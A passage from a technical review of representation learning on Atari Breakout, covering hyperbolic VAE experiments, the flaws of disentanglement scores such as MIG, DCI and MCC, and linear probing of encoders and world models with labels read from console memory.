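Cho, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Rotated Hyperbolic Wrapped Normal Distribution for Hierarchical Representation Learning*, repeated the Breakout experiment with several kinds of encoder noise. They trained on 90,000 DQN frames, tested on 10,000, and labelled each frame with its score. The hyperbolic models differed in the shape of the noise:

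- **Equal:** the same amount in every direction.
- **Separate:** a different amount for each latent, as in an ordinary VAE.
- **Full:** any covariance matrix.
- **Rotated:** separate amounts, after turning the axes of the noise so that one points away from the origin. This was their own proposal.

The table gives the correlation between the score and the length of the code.

| Model | 10 latents | 15 latents | 20 latents |
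|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 0.379 | 0.436 | 0.479 |
| Hyperbolic, equal noise | 0.513 | 0.598 | 0.607 |
| Hyperbolic, separate noise | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
| Hyperbolic, full covariance | 0.483 | 0.520 | 0.563 |
| Hyperbolic, rotated noise | 0.497 | 0.556 | 0.561 |

Every hyperbolic model did better than the ordinary VAE of the same size, which supports the main finding of Nagano and colleagues. But the correlations are much lower. Even at the highest correlation, 0.607, the length explains only about 37% of the variance in the score.

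Part of the gap comes from a different definition of length. Cho and colleagues mapped each hyperbolic code into a ball of radius 1, where a code at distance r from the origin has the length

sinh r / (cosh r + 1) = tanh(r/2)

This is 0.76 for r = 2, 0.987 for r = 5 and 0.9999 for r = 10, so the mapping squeezes distant codes together. It keeps all codes in the same order of distance, so the choice of definition changes an ordinary correlation but would not have affected a rank correlation.

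The difference in definition does not explain the whole gap. Cho and colleagues also ran the code that Nagano and colleagues had published, averaging four runs. They got a correlation of 0.616 with the original definition of length and 0.501 with their own definition. The published figure was 0.846, so it looks too high or depends on details that the released code does not reproduce.

The model with equal noise had the highest correlation at every size, but it fitted the test frames slightly worse than the others. Its objective also does the least to align anything with the axes, because when the noise is equal in every direction, rotating the code changes neither term. Such a rotation changes what each latent encodes but preserves the code's length.

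The distances between codes are also not enough to put the start of the game at the origin, because moving all the codes together through hyperbolic space preserves those distances but changes how far each code is from the origin. Cho and colleagues demonstrated this with a hierarchy of words. With 20 latents, the root's code had a length of 0.024 when training began near zero and 0.801 when it began near one, though both models represented the hierarchy equally well. In a VAE, the prior pulls the codes towards the origin, which removes most of the freedom to move them together.

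### Why the number of blocks is a difficult factor

The decoder cannot locate the gaps from the count alone. The count carries at most 6.8 bits of information, and specifying which 54 blocks remain could take up to another 104 bits. In the idealised linear model described earlier, the count had its own latent because all the blocks varied together. The more the gaps cluster in particular rows or columns, the more a VAE gains from latents that encode those patterns, and each of these latents carries part of the count.

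The block count is also related to other variables. Within one wall, the count can only decrease, since neither moving the paddle nor losing a life restores a block. Many identifiability proofs assume the factors are independent. Others, such as the one by Simon and colleagues, allow dependence but require every combination of values to be possible. The table shows whether each assumption holds for frames from the first wall.

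| Blocks left, paired with | Independent in recorded play? | Every combination possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Lives | No, both fall during a game | Yes, though some are rare |
| Score | No, every block removed adds points | No, with 100 blocks left the score is between 8 and 38 |
| Height of the ball | No, gaps give the ball more room | No, a ball above the wall needs at least six gaps |
| Position of the paddle | Roughly | Yes |

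The score and the ball's height both have upper limits because the ball cannot occupy a standing block. To reach the two 7-point rows, the ball must remove at least one block from each of the four rows below, for 10 points. Eight missing blocks are therefore worth at most 10 + 4 · 7 = 38 points. To get above the wall, the ball must pass through all six rows, so at least one block must be missing from each. No frame from the first wall can show the ball above it with more than 102 blocks left. If we plot the frames by block count and ball height, one corner of the rectangle is empty. The proof by Simon and colleagues starts from such corners, so it does not cover this case.

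The score is a more serious problem than the ball. A researcher could keep only frames in which the ball is below the wall, where any ball position could occur with any arrangement of blocks. But the arrangement of blocks determines the score, so no selection of real frames can vary the score while the wall stays the same. Brown and colleagues masked the score, which removes it as a visible factor.

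A method can still work when these assumptions fail. A competent player keeps the paddle near the ball, so their positions are not independent either, yet Higgins and colleagues found a latent that moved the paddle. But the paddle is one object that moves along one line, while the wall has 108 blocks, and nothing in the picture singles out the number remaining as the quantity to encode.

The number of remaining blocks poses a further difficulty for the 2016 study's approach because it is discrete. Higgins and colleagues argued that disentangling depends on factors that vary smoothly and are densely sampled, and they left discrete factors to future work. When they sampled fewer values of the factors in their shape images, disentanglement dropped. A single game of Breakout does pass through the counts in small steps, since losing one block changes the picture only slightly. But each game follows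 a different path through the possible arrangements of remaining blocks.

### Telling a count from a clock

A latent that correlates with the number of blocks may really follow the progress of the game. Suppose that all games last equally long and that each removes blocks at a steady pace. The pace differs between games, with a standard deviation of s times its average. Over all the frames, the correlation between elapsed time and the number of blocks removed is then

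1/√(1 + 4s²)

If the pace varies by 30% (s = 0.3), the correlation is 0.86. A latent that encoded only elapsed time would therefore correlate with the number of blocks left about as strongly as the length of the code correlated with reward in the experiment by Nagano and colleagues.

Frames in which the two quantities come apart can settle the matter. The simplest are two frames with equal block counts from different times. A latent for the count should have the same value in both, and a latent for time should not. Other pairs separate the count from the score:

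| Frames compared | Latent for the count | Latent for the score | Latent for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full first wall and the full second wall | same | changes | changes |
| The same wall before and after losing a life | same | same | changes |
| 98 blocks with 10 points, and 98 blocks with 28 points, equally late in the game | same | changes | same |
| 102 blocks with 6 points, and 105 blocks with 6 points, equally late in the game | changes | same | same |

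In the third row, one player has removed ten 1-point blocks. The other has opened a tunnel through all six rows for 24 points and removed four more 1-point blocks.

The first row is the clearest test, because the block count jumps back to 108 while the score and time continue. It requires a player who can clear a wall, which takes 432 points. The programs that Brown and colleagues trained averaged about 390 points, so even recordings of fairly strong play may contain few frames from after the reset.

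An encoder that receives only one or two frames can estimate the time only from what is visible, such as the lives, the score and the wall. Two frames that look identical get identical codes however far apart they were recorded, so a useful pair must differ in some visible sign of time. The pair in the second row, for example, differs in the number of lives.

For the same reason, the idle games of Brown and colleagues could show what their drifting latents encode. With the score and lives masked and the ball never released, the picture hardly changes for 7,000 steps. If the latents stop drifting in these games, they don't encode time itself, and the wall of blocks is the most likely source of the drift in ordinary games. Comparing frames with the same number of blocks but different gaps would then show whether the latents encode the number of blocks or the positions of the missing ones.

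## Scoring how well single latents match known factors

Most of the evidence that single latents match meaningful variables in Breakout comes from latent traversals, which test the decoder but not the encoder. Researchers also pick by eye which traversals to publish. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) consider traversals useful for spotting failures but unsuitable for comparing methods. A fair comparison would need traversals from many starting images, random seeds and stages of training, and a person would have to judge every picture.

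Numerical scores replace this judgement with a calculation that compares codes with the true values of the factors. All the usual scores require these values, as *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) points out. For Breakout, researchers can read them from the console's memory. The scores measure different things, so a code can do well on one and badly on another.

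### Guessing which factor stayed fixed

Higgins and colleagues introduced a score with the β-VAE in 2017. It measures how easily a simple classifier can tell from the code which factor stayed the same:

1. Choose a factor at random, such as the number of blocks.
2. Generate L pairs of images. Both images in a pair have the same value of the chosen factor, and all other factors vary at random.
3. Encode both images and compute the absolute difference between their means, |μ(x) − μ(x′)|, for each latent.
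4. Average these differences over the L pairs.
5. Repeat this many times, and train a linear classifier to predict the chosen factor from the averages.

The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one latent tracks only the number of blocks, its average difference is close to zero whenever that number stays fixed, so the classifier can easily recognise these cases.

However, a mixed code can also reach 100%. Suppose we rotate the code (b, p) by 30 degrees:

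u = 0.87b − 0.5p and v = 0.5b + 0.87p

If b stays fixed and p changes by Δp, then u changes by 0.5|Δp| and v by 0.87|Δp|. If p stays fixed, u changes more than v. The classifier can therefore identify which variable stayed fixed every time by comparing the two differences, and the same is true for any rotation of less than 45 degrees. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) criticises the score for not detecting axis alignment.

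Kim and Mnih found another flaw. The classifier can identify one factor by elimination. Their β-VAE, trained on dSprites, encoded position and size but ignored rotation. The classifier still scored 100%, because whenever the latents for position and size all changed, the fixed factor had to be rotation.

Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, fixes one factor across a batch of images. It divides each latent by its standard deviation over the dataset and records which latent varies least within the batch. A majority vote then assigns each latent to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. This deals with the missing factor, but the code rotated by 30 degrees still scores 100%, because u varies less than v when b is fixed (variances of 0.25 and 0.75) and v varies less than u by the same amount when p is fixed.

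*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives counterexamples to both the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores. In one code, each of three latents copied one of two factors, chosen at random each time, and the β-VAE score was 0.9967. In another, every latent was a weighted sum of all three factors with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the FactorVAE score was 1.

### The mutual information gap

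Chen and colleagues proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which penalises such mixing. The mutual information between a latent z and a factor v is

I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z)

where H(v) is the entropy of v, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and H(v|z) is the uncertainty that remains once z is known. For each of the K factors, the MIG takes the two latents with the most information about it and subtracts the second from the first:

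MIG = (1/K) · Σₖ [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

The result lies between 0 and 1. If both factors are normally distributed, u carries 1 bit about b in the code rotated by 30 degrees, and v carries 0.21 bits. If b has an entropy of about 6 bits, its part of the score is only (1 − 0.21)/6 = 0.13. At 45 degrees both latents are equally informative, so the gap is zero.

The MIG can be high even when one latent encodes several factors. Suppose one latent stores the number of blocks in its integer part and the paddle's position in its fractional part, and the other latents store nothing. That latent has full information about both factors, so the MIG is 1. Noise in a VAE would normally blur the fractional part, but milder cases occur. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that on simple data a large β can gather all the factors in one latent and make the MIG large, and its experiments exclude such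 models.

The mutual information also has to be estimated, which Locatello and colleagues do by sorting each latent's values for 10,000 images into 20 bins. A latent binned this way can carry at most log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. Even a perfect latent could then reach a gap of only 0.64 if the block count had its maximum entropy of 6.8 bits, unless the counts were binned as well.

### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

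In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) train a probe to predict each factor from the whole code, then examine how much the prediction depends on each latent. Their framework is called DCI after its three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.

Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of latent i for predicting factor j. The disentanglement score of latent i is

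Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log_K Pᵢⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ

This is 1 if the latent matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is a weighted average:

D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, with ρᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ / Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

The weights ρᵢ keep empty latents from affecting the result. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor instead of each latent, so it is high when the probe predicts a factor from a single latent. Informativeness is the probe's prediction error. Disentanglement corresponds to modularity, and completeness to compactness.

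The choice of probe can change both the scores and which model ranks higher. Eastwood and Williams trained models with ten latents on pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. With lasso, a linear probe that penalises large weights, the ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and the β-VAE 0.66. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the VAE scored 0.86 and the β-VAE 0.90.

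Sepliarskaia and colleagues show that the formula can score a good code too low and a poor one too high. Suppose there are 11 factors, and each latent has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the others. Most people would call this code well disentangled, but it scores only 0.6 because the many small shares add up to a large entropy. In a second example with two factors, one latent encodes the first factor perfectly and the other barely encodes the second. The code still scores 0.957 because the weak latent has little weight.

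### The mean correlation coefficient

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) assigns each factor its own latent and averages the absolute correlations of the pairs:

MCC = (1/K) · max_π Σⱼ |corr(vⱼ, z_π(j))|

Here π ranges over all ways of assigning latents to factors without using any latent twice. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment without trying them all. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares ranks instead, so it also gives 1 when a latent follows a factor along a curve that always rises or always falls.

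In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 papers on nonlinear ICA and on learning causal variables. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, the most common score, while nine relied on R² and two on DCI.

The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) also uses single latents. For continuous factors, it measures how well a straight-line fit predicts a factor from each latent, then averages the gap in R² between the best latent and the second-best. Because the fit is a straight line, the score can be low even when each latent determines a factor exactly. In another example by Sepliarskaia and colleagues, each latent was the fifteenth power of one factor, and the SAP score was 0.32.

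### Four scores for one code

The following invented example has three latents and three factors, with the ball's height standing for the ball. The table gives the absolute correlations.

| | Remaining blocks | Paddle | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| z₂ | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| z₃ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The best assignment pairs z₁ with the blocks, z₂ with the paddle and z₃ with the ball, so the MCC is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 0.63. The ball is barely represented despite this moderately good score. Its assigned latent explains only 4% of its variance, and a linear prediction from all three latents explains 13% if the latents are uncorrelated. The ball is more strongly correlated with z₂, but that latent is already assigned to the paddle.

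SAP uses only the squares of these correlations. The gaps are 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 for the blocks, 0.64 − 0.01 = 0.63 for the paddle and 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 for the ball, and their average is 0.47.

For DCI, the correlations can stand in for the importances that a probe would supply:

| | Shares for blocks, paddle and ball | Dᵢ | Weight ρᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| z₂ | 0.08, 0.67, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
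| z₃ | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The weighted average is 0.38. If we use squared correlations as importances instead, it rises to 0.73, because squaring shrinks small entries by a larger factor than large ones. The latent code hasn't changed, so a DCI score means little unless the researchers say how they measured importance.

Completeness measures how concentrated a factor's importances are, regardless of their size. It is 0.28 for the blocks and 0.39 for the ball, even though the code represents the blocks far better.

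The MIG can't be computed from correlations alone, so consider a simpler code in which the blocks, the paddle and the ball each have a perfect latent. Suppose that 64 block counts occur equally often, so the count has an entropy of 6 bits. We can then split the count over two latents that carry 3 bits each. One stores which group of eight consecutive counts the frame's count belongs to, and the other stores its position within that group.

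| Where the count is stored | Best latent | Second-best latent | Gap for the blocks | Highest correlation with the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one latent | 6 bits | 0 bits | 1 | 1 |
| On one latent, with a copy on another | 6 bits | 6 bits | 0 | 1 |
| Split evenly over two latents | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 | 0.99 |

In the second and third rows, the overall MIG falls from 1 to 0.67. The MCC hardly changes because it leaves out the extra latent. In the third row, the latent for the group gives the count to within four blocks, which may be good enough for a person reading the code. The other latent has a correlation of only 0.12 with the count, but both latents affect the MIG equally because each carries 3 bits.

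### Codes with known properties

In their study of more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues compared the rankings that six scores produced. All the scores except modularity agreed strongly with one another on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. Even strong agreement would not prove the scores right, since they could share a flaw.

Joshi and colleagues therefore tested scores on codes whose quality they knew in advance. They drew the factors at random and calculated the latents from them, for example by rescaling each factor or mixing all of them with a matrix. Because they trained no encoders, any misleading result comes from the score. Most tests used five factors, 1,000 samples and five repetitions.

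They set four requirements for a good score:

1. It does not change when the factors become correlated but the encoder stays the same.
2. It is 1 if the code recovers every quantity that can vary freely, and lower if any of these is missing.
3. It does not change when a code stores the same factors equally well in more latents.
4. It is close to 0 for a code that has nothing to do with the factors.

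None of the scores they tested meets all four.

| Score | Correlated factors | Missing factors | Extra latents | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

**Correlated factors.** Joshi and colleagues explain the problem with two factors that have correlation ρ and a code that mixes them:

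z₁ = v₁ + εv₂ and z₂ = εv₁ + v₂, with ε between 0 and 1

The correlation between each latent and its main factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the correlation between a latent and its main factor is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9, although the mixing is the same. It approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1, because a mixture of two strongly correlated factors correlates strongly with both. In the simulations, the MCC of mixed codes rose as high as 0.97.

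Correlation between factors can also lower a mixed latent's score. If a latent stores the difference between two factors, as u does in the 45-degree code, its correlation with b is √((1 − ρ)/2), which falls from 0.71 to 0.22 as ρ rises from 0 to 0.9.

DCI disentanglement drops to nearly zero for codes that are even moderately mixed, so they are hard to distinguish from codes with no information. MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, although the code had a separate latent for each factor. R² was stable, but a linear probe can undo any invertible mixing, so R² cannot show whether a factor has its own latent.

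**Missing factors.** The researchers started with ten independent factors and removed latents one at a time. The MCC stayed at 1 even when only one latent was left, because their version averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by the total number of factors, as in the formula above, would give 0.1. R² correctly fell in proportion to the number removed.

The evidence on DCI disentanglement is inconsistent. The paper proves that the score approaches 1 in large samples no matter how many factors are missing, and its overview reports a perfect score with nine of ten factors missing. But a more detailed plot in the same paper is described as showing a steady decline in the score.

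Removing a factor loses no information if the remaining factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 after its removal. When a factor depended on two others jointly, R² and DCI wrongly fell after its removal. The MCC stayed at 1 in both cases, but only because missing factors never lower it. In Breakout, the number of blocks left is the sum of the numbers left in the six rows. If a code has one latent per row, a linear probe would therefore recover the total, but no single latent would correspond to it.

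Having more latents than factors can distort these scores. Codes that stored each factor as a sine and a cosine had an MCC of only about 0.85, because neither latent is perfectly correlated with the factor. A similar scheme with ten times as many latents as factors scored about 0.65. DCI disentanglement was inflated instead, rising from 0.42 to 0.80 for linearly mixed codes as the number of latents grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. R² dropped sharply for one kind of nonlinear code, although the paper's overview lists R² as robust to extra latents.

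### The noise floor

For the fourth requirement, Joshi and colleagues report that pure noise gets an MCC of 0.83 when the number of latents equals the number of factors and is half the number of samples.

They explain this by the way the MCC selects its pairs. Two unrelated quantities rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. With n samples, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The MCC picks a good match for each factor from m latents, and the largest of m such correlations is roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations from zero. A random code should therefore score about

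√(2 ln m / n)

The paper compares this formula with the observed scores. The formula's values match a code with ten latents, which gives the sample sizes in the second column.

| Latents per sample (m/n) | Samples, if m = 10 | Formula | Reported MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns to approximations that are poor for small samples, but this seems insufficient. With 20 samples, two independent normal variables have a correlation beyond ±0.83 less than once in 100,000 tries, so the best matches among ten latents should not average 0.83. The reported scores are closer to √(m/n), which is 0.71 for m/n = 0.5. Fitting a weighted sum of all the latents to an unrelated factor produces roughly this correlation, so an additional fitting step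 may have inflated the scores, but this is a guess.

The formula also conflicts with the paper's rule that the MCC is unreliable once m/n exceeds 0.1. With 1,000 latents and 2,000 samples, m/n is again 0.5, but the formula gives a floor of only 0.08. The number of samples matters much more than the ratio. Scoring a random code with the same numbers of latents, factors and samples, which the paper also recommends, avoids the problem because it measures the floor directly.

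### Blocks, score and time

Breakout combines several of these difficulties because the number of blocks left, the score and the elapsed time all change together. In the earlier example, time had a correlation of about 0.86 with the number of blocks removed. If its correlation with the score is the same, a code with three latents that all store the elapsed time would have an MCC of (1 + 0.86 + 0.86)/3 = 0.91 for the three factors, although it contains no separate information about the blocks or the score.

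The MIG would have the opposite problem. Even if the blocks, the score and the time each had a perfect latent, the latent for the score would contain much of the information about the blocks, so the gap would be small. *SimVAE* (2019) scores the true factors against themselves to find the MIG of a perfect code. On dSprites, where the factors are independent, this reference value is 1, and the model in the paper scored 0.32. For Breakout it would be well below 1, and a model's MIG should be compared with that value.

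The β-VAE and FactorVAE metrics need images in which one factor stays fixed while all the others vary freely. Ordinary Breakout cannot produce such images because the blocks left in the wall limit the possible game scores.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² helps to establish whether the code contains the number of blocks at all, but finding out whether one latent tracks it requires a separate test. Joshi and colleagues also did not examine discrete factors or encoders that output probability distributions, as a VAE's does, and the Breakout problem involves both.

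### Controls for a Breakout test

A study that claims to have found a latent for the number of blocks should include at least four controls.

The first control is a random code with the same number of latents, scored on the same frames. Independent noise is a weak control for a game because real latents and the number of blocks both change gradually. A stricter version pairs the codes from one game with the block counts from another game at the same elapsed time. Any remaining correlation comes from the general course of a game, not from the blocks on the screen.

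The second is a set of test frames in which the factors are less correlated than in ordinary play. Researchers could collect frames from many games at the same elapsed time and calculate the correlation between each latent and the number of blocks in those frames. A latent that stored only time would be constant across them, so its correlation of 0.86 would disappear. Doing the same for frames with equal scores is harder, because the number of blocks varies much less when the score is fixed.

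A study also needs to train models with several random seeds and should report all their scores, because a single good model could be a lucky run. Chen and colleagues found that the better half of their β-TCVAE runs had fairly high MIG scores, while the other half could still do poorly.

Finally, the study should state how many independent samples it has for each latent. Joshi and colleagues found that the MCC usually stabilised with about 100 samples, while R² and DCI needed around 500 or more. These figures assume independent samples, but consecutive frames of Breakout are almost identical, and the number of blocks goes from full to empty only once per wall. For 20 latents, the formula for the noise floor gives 0.02 with 10,000 independent frames, but 0.55 if those frames come from 20 games and each game counts as only one sample. The true noise floor lies between the two, so the number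 of games matters as well as the number of frames.

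## Testing representations with probes and interventions

To test whether a latent tracks the remaining blocks, a researcher needs the true number of blocks in every frame, which they can get from the console's memory. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, and *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) explains that these bytes must hold the complete state of a game, which a single frame does not show.

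### Labels from the console's memory

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used commented source code to identify which bytes of RAM store which variables in 22 games. Their Atari Annotated RAM Interface (AtariARI) returns the variables' values with each frame. It covers 308 variables, including 35 for Breakout: one for the paddle's position, two for the ball's, one in a category for scores, clocks and lives, and 31 that they class as miscellaneous.

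Anand and colleagues give the existence of each block in Breakout as an example of a miscellaneous variable, and do not mention a counter of blocks hit or blocks left. There are 108 blocks but only 31 variables, so some variables must describe several blocks. *RAM extraction mode*, from the documentation of OCAtari, another tool that reads Atari memory, explains that Breakout uses the separate bits of a byte to show or hide objects, usually with 1 for shown. One byte can therefore describe eight blocks, and adding up the bits that represent blocks gives the number left.

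When each bit of a byte records whether one block is left, the byte's numerical value does not measure how many blocks remain. In binary, 127 is 01111111, which stands for seven blocks, and 128 is 10000000, which stands for one block. The two walls differ in all eight positions. A probe that predicted 127 instead of 128 would be off by one in the byte's value but by six in the number of blocks. Researchers therefore need to separate the bits before fitting a regression to them.

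Published totals for AtariARI's labelled variables also differ. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 10 for Breakout and 14 for Space Invaders, whereas Anand and colleagues list 35 and 7. A study of the blocks should therefore state which bytes it read and how it converted them into a block count.

### Linear probes on Breakout frames

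Anand and colleagues used the labels to compare several ways of training an encoder. They froze each trained encoder and fitted a separate probe for every variable. Each probe was a linear classifier that took all 256 numbers in the code and chose among the 256 values a byte can have. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used another 5,000 to decide when to stop, and tested it on 10,000. They also removed any duplicates between the training and test frames.

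Each probe's F1 score combines the share of its predictions of a value that are correct with the share of that value's occurrences that it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the Breakout results for frames from a player that pressed buttons at random and for frames from a trained player.

| Encoder | Random player | Trained player |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guesses the commonest value) | 0.17 | 0.09 |
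| Untrained network | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| VAE | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Next-frame prediction | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Spatiotemporal DeepInfomax (ST-DIM) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Trained on the labels | 0.94 | 0.87 |

ST-DIM, the method Anand and colleagues proposed, has no decoder. It trains the encoder to distinguish consecutive pairs of frames from non-consecutive pairs by comparing features of one frame with features of small patches of the other. On the random player's frames, it scored 0.31 higher than the VAE, which barely improved on an untrained network. On the trained player's frames, it scored only 0.07 higher than the VAE.

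The scores in both columns are averages over categories, and Breakout has variables in four of them. The wall therefore counts for about a quarter of each score, and neither column measures how well the codes represent the number of blocks. Anand and colleagues also dropped every variable with an entropy below 0.6. A random player removes few blocks, and a byte that has one value in 95% of frames and a second value in the rest has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the random player's data may have left out much of the wall.

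The trained player's frames are more useful for this purpose. It averaged 580 points, so its games should often reach the second wall, where the number of blocks is easiest to tell apart from the score and the time. However, the researchers made it act randomly 20% of the time when they collected frames, which may have shortened its games.

Across all 22 games, the VAE's average F1 was 0.18 for small objects such as balls, about the same as the untrained network's 0.19, but 0.63 for miscellaneous variables. Anand and colleagues explain that a model trained to reconstruct pixels can omit an object that covers only a few of them with little increase in error. In Breakout, this problem affects the ball much more than the blocks, which together cover many pixels.

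Contrastive methods can fail in a different way, by relying on one easily recognised feature. In Boxing, CPC scored 0.79 for the on-screen clock and at most 0.19 for any coordinate of the two boxers. The VAE scored 0.03 for the clock and between 0.16 and 0.33 for the coordinates.

Anand and colleagues state that they measure only explicitness, the degree to which a linear function recovers the factors, and not disentanglement. ST-DIM's objective also does not favour putting each factor in its own latent. It scores a pair of frames as φᵀWψ, where φ is the code of one frame, ψ describes a patch of the other and W is a learned matrix. If we rotate the code to Rφ and replace W by RW, the score is unchanged, since φᵀRᵀRWψ = φᵀWψ. So although ST-DIM has the best probe scores, its objective constrains the choice of axes no more than a plain autoencoder's does.

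A probe may also read variables that don't affect how a network plays. When Anand and colleagues probed the trained player's features, the F1 score for Breakout was 0.23, below the untrained network's 0.34, even though the player averaged 580 points. One of the paper's reviewers for the 2019 machine-learning conference NeurIPS wrote that it remains an open question which of the decodable information is really important.

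### Clear reconstructions with poor probe scores

Tupper and Neshatian (2020), in *Evaluating Learned State Representations for Atari*, applied AtariARI to plain autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs with β = 4. They trained each type with 10 to 100 latents on Asteroids, Boxing, Ms Pacman and Pong. They predicted positions with regression instead of classification, because a classifier treats a one-pixel error the same as a 100-pixel error. Regression suits the number of blocks for the same reason. Their probes also had a hidden layer, so the probes could decode factors that the latents encode nonlinearly.

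The quality of an autoencoder's reconstructions did not reliably indicate its probe scores. In Boxing, all three types of autoencoder drew the boxers in the right places, but the R² for their positions never rose much above 0.6. In Pong, a plain autoencoder with ten latents still drew the ball clearly, although the probe's score for the ball was much lower than with larger codes. The VAE and the β-VAE drew Boxing's clock and game scores equally badly, but probes predicted these values much better from the VAE's code.

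If the decoder draws the ball in the right place, the code must contain the ball's position, because the code is the decoder's only input. Running the decoder and then locating the ball in the picture would be a very accurate probe. Tupper and Neshatian conclude that reconstructions can be deceptive, but their probe's low R² shows that a small network could not extract the position from the available examples. They themselves suggest that the information was too highly compressed for their probe.

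The plain autoencoder did best overall, and in Pong the β-VAE did worst. But a probe with a hidden layer can recover variables even when they are heavily mixed across latent dimensions, so these results do not show that the plain autoencoder had the more meaningful latents. The results also come from one model for each type, size and game, so some of the differences may be due to the random seed.

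### Probing IRIS and DIAMOND

The most detailed probing of Breakout concerns world models, which are networks that learn to predict what a game will show next. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examines two of them, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS contains an autoencoder with a discrete code, which represents a 64-by-64-pixel frame as a four-by-four grid of tokens, each picked from a list of 512. A ten-layer transformer then predicts the tokens of later frames. DIAMOND has no such code and produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. Its network narrows to a bottleneck and widens again, with connections that let details skip the bottleneck.

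Zhang recorded the activity of every layer on 10,000 frames per game and took the true value of each factor from console memory. For each layer and factor, Zhang fitted a linear probe that penalises large weights (ridge regression) and a nonlinear probe with two layers. Zhang divided the frames into five parts and tested each probe on the part left out of its training. The table gives the best R² over all layers for Breakout.

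| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
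| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are weak evidence of what the models learned, because a linear probe does almost as well on the raw pixels. The frame displays the score as digits, and during the first wall the score is also a weighted sum of the 108 patches that show the blocks. The number of blocks is an even simpler sum of these patches. Zhang did not probe for it, but a linear probe on raw pixels should reach an R² close to 1. Any code from which the wall can be accurately reconstructed will then contain the number of blocks, and a high R² from a probe on that code would only confirm this.

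The ball is the more informative case. An R² of 0.85 would still mean a typical error of about 18 pixels if the ball's positions were spread evenly across a screen 160 pixels wide. Both models did much better in Pong, where the linear probes reached an R² of 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has no blocks and fewer objects.

The comparison with raw pixels probably overstates how much the models added. A weighted sum can locate a ball on an empty background by multiplying each pixel's brightness by its column number. But a probe must learn at least 4,096 weights, one per pixel, from 8,000 frames, and each pixel shows the ball in only a few of them. With p inputs unrelated to a factor, ordinary regression on n examples gives an R² of about −p/(n − p) on new data, which is −1.05 here. Strongly negative values such as −1.31 are therefore a sign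 of overfitting, and more frames or a larger penalty on the weights might have helped.

The control with an untrained model is also puzzling, because its R² was below −1 even for the paddle and the score, which raw pixels predict almost perfectly. An untrained network usually preserves much of its input, as it did in the experiments of Anand and colleagues. This control therefore does not show how much of the 0.85 is due to training.

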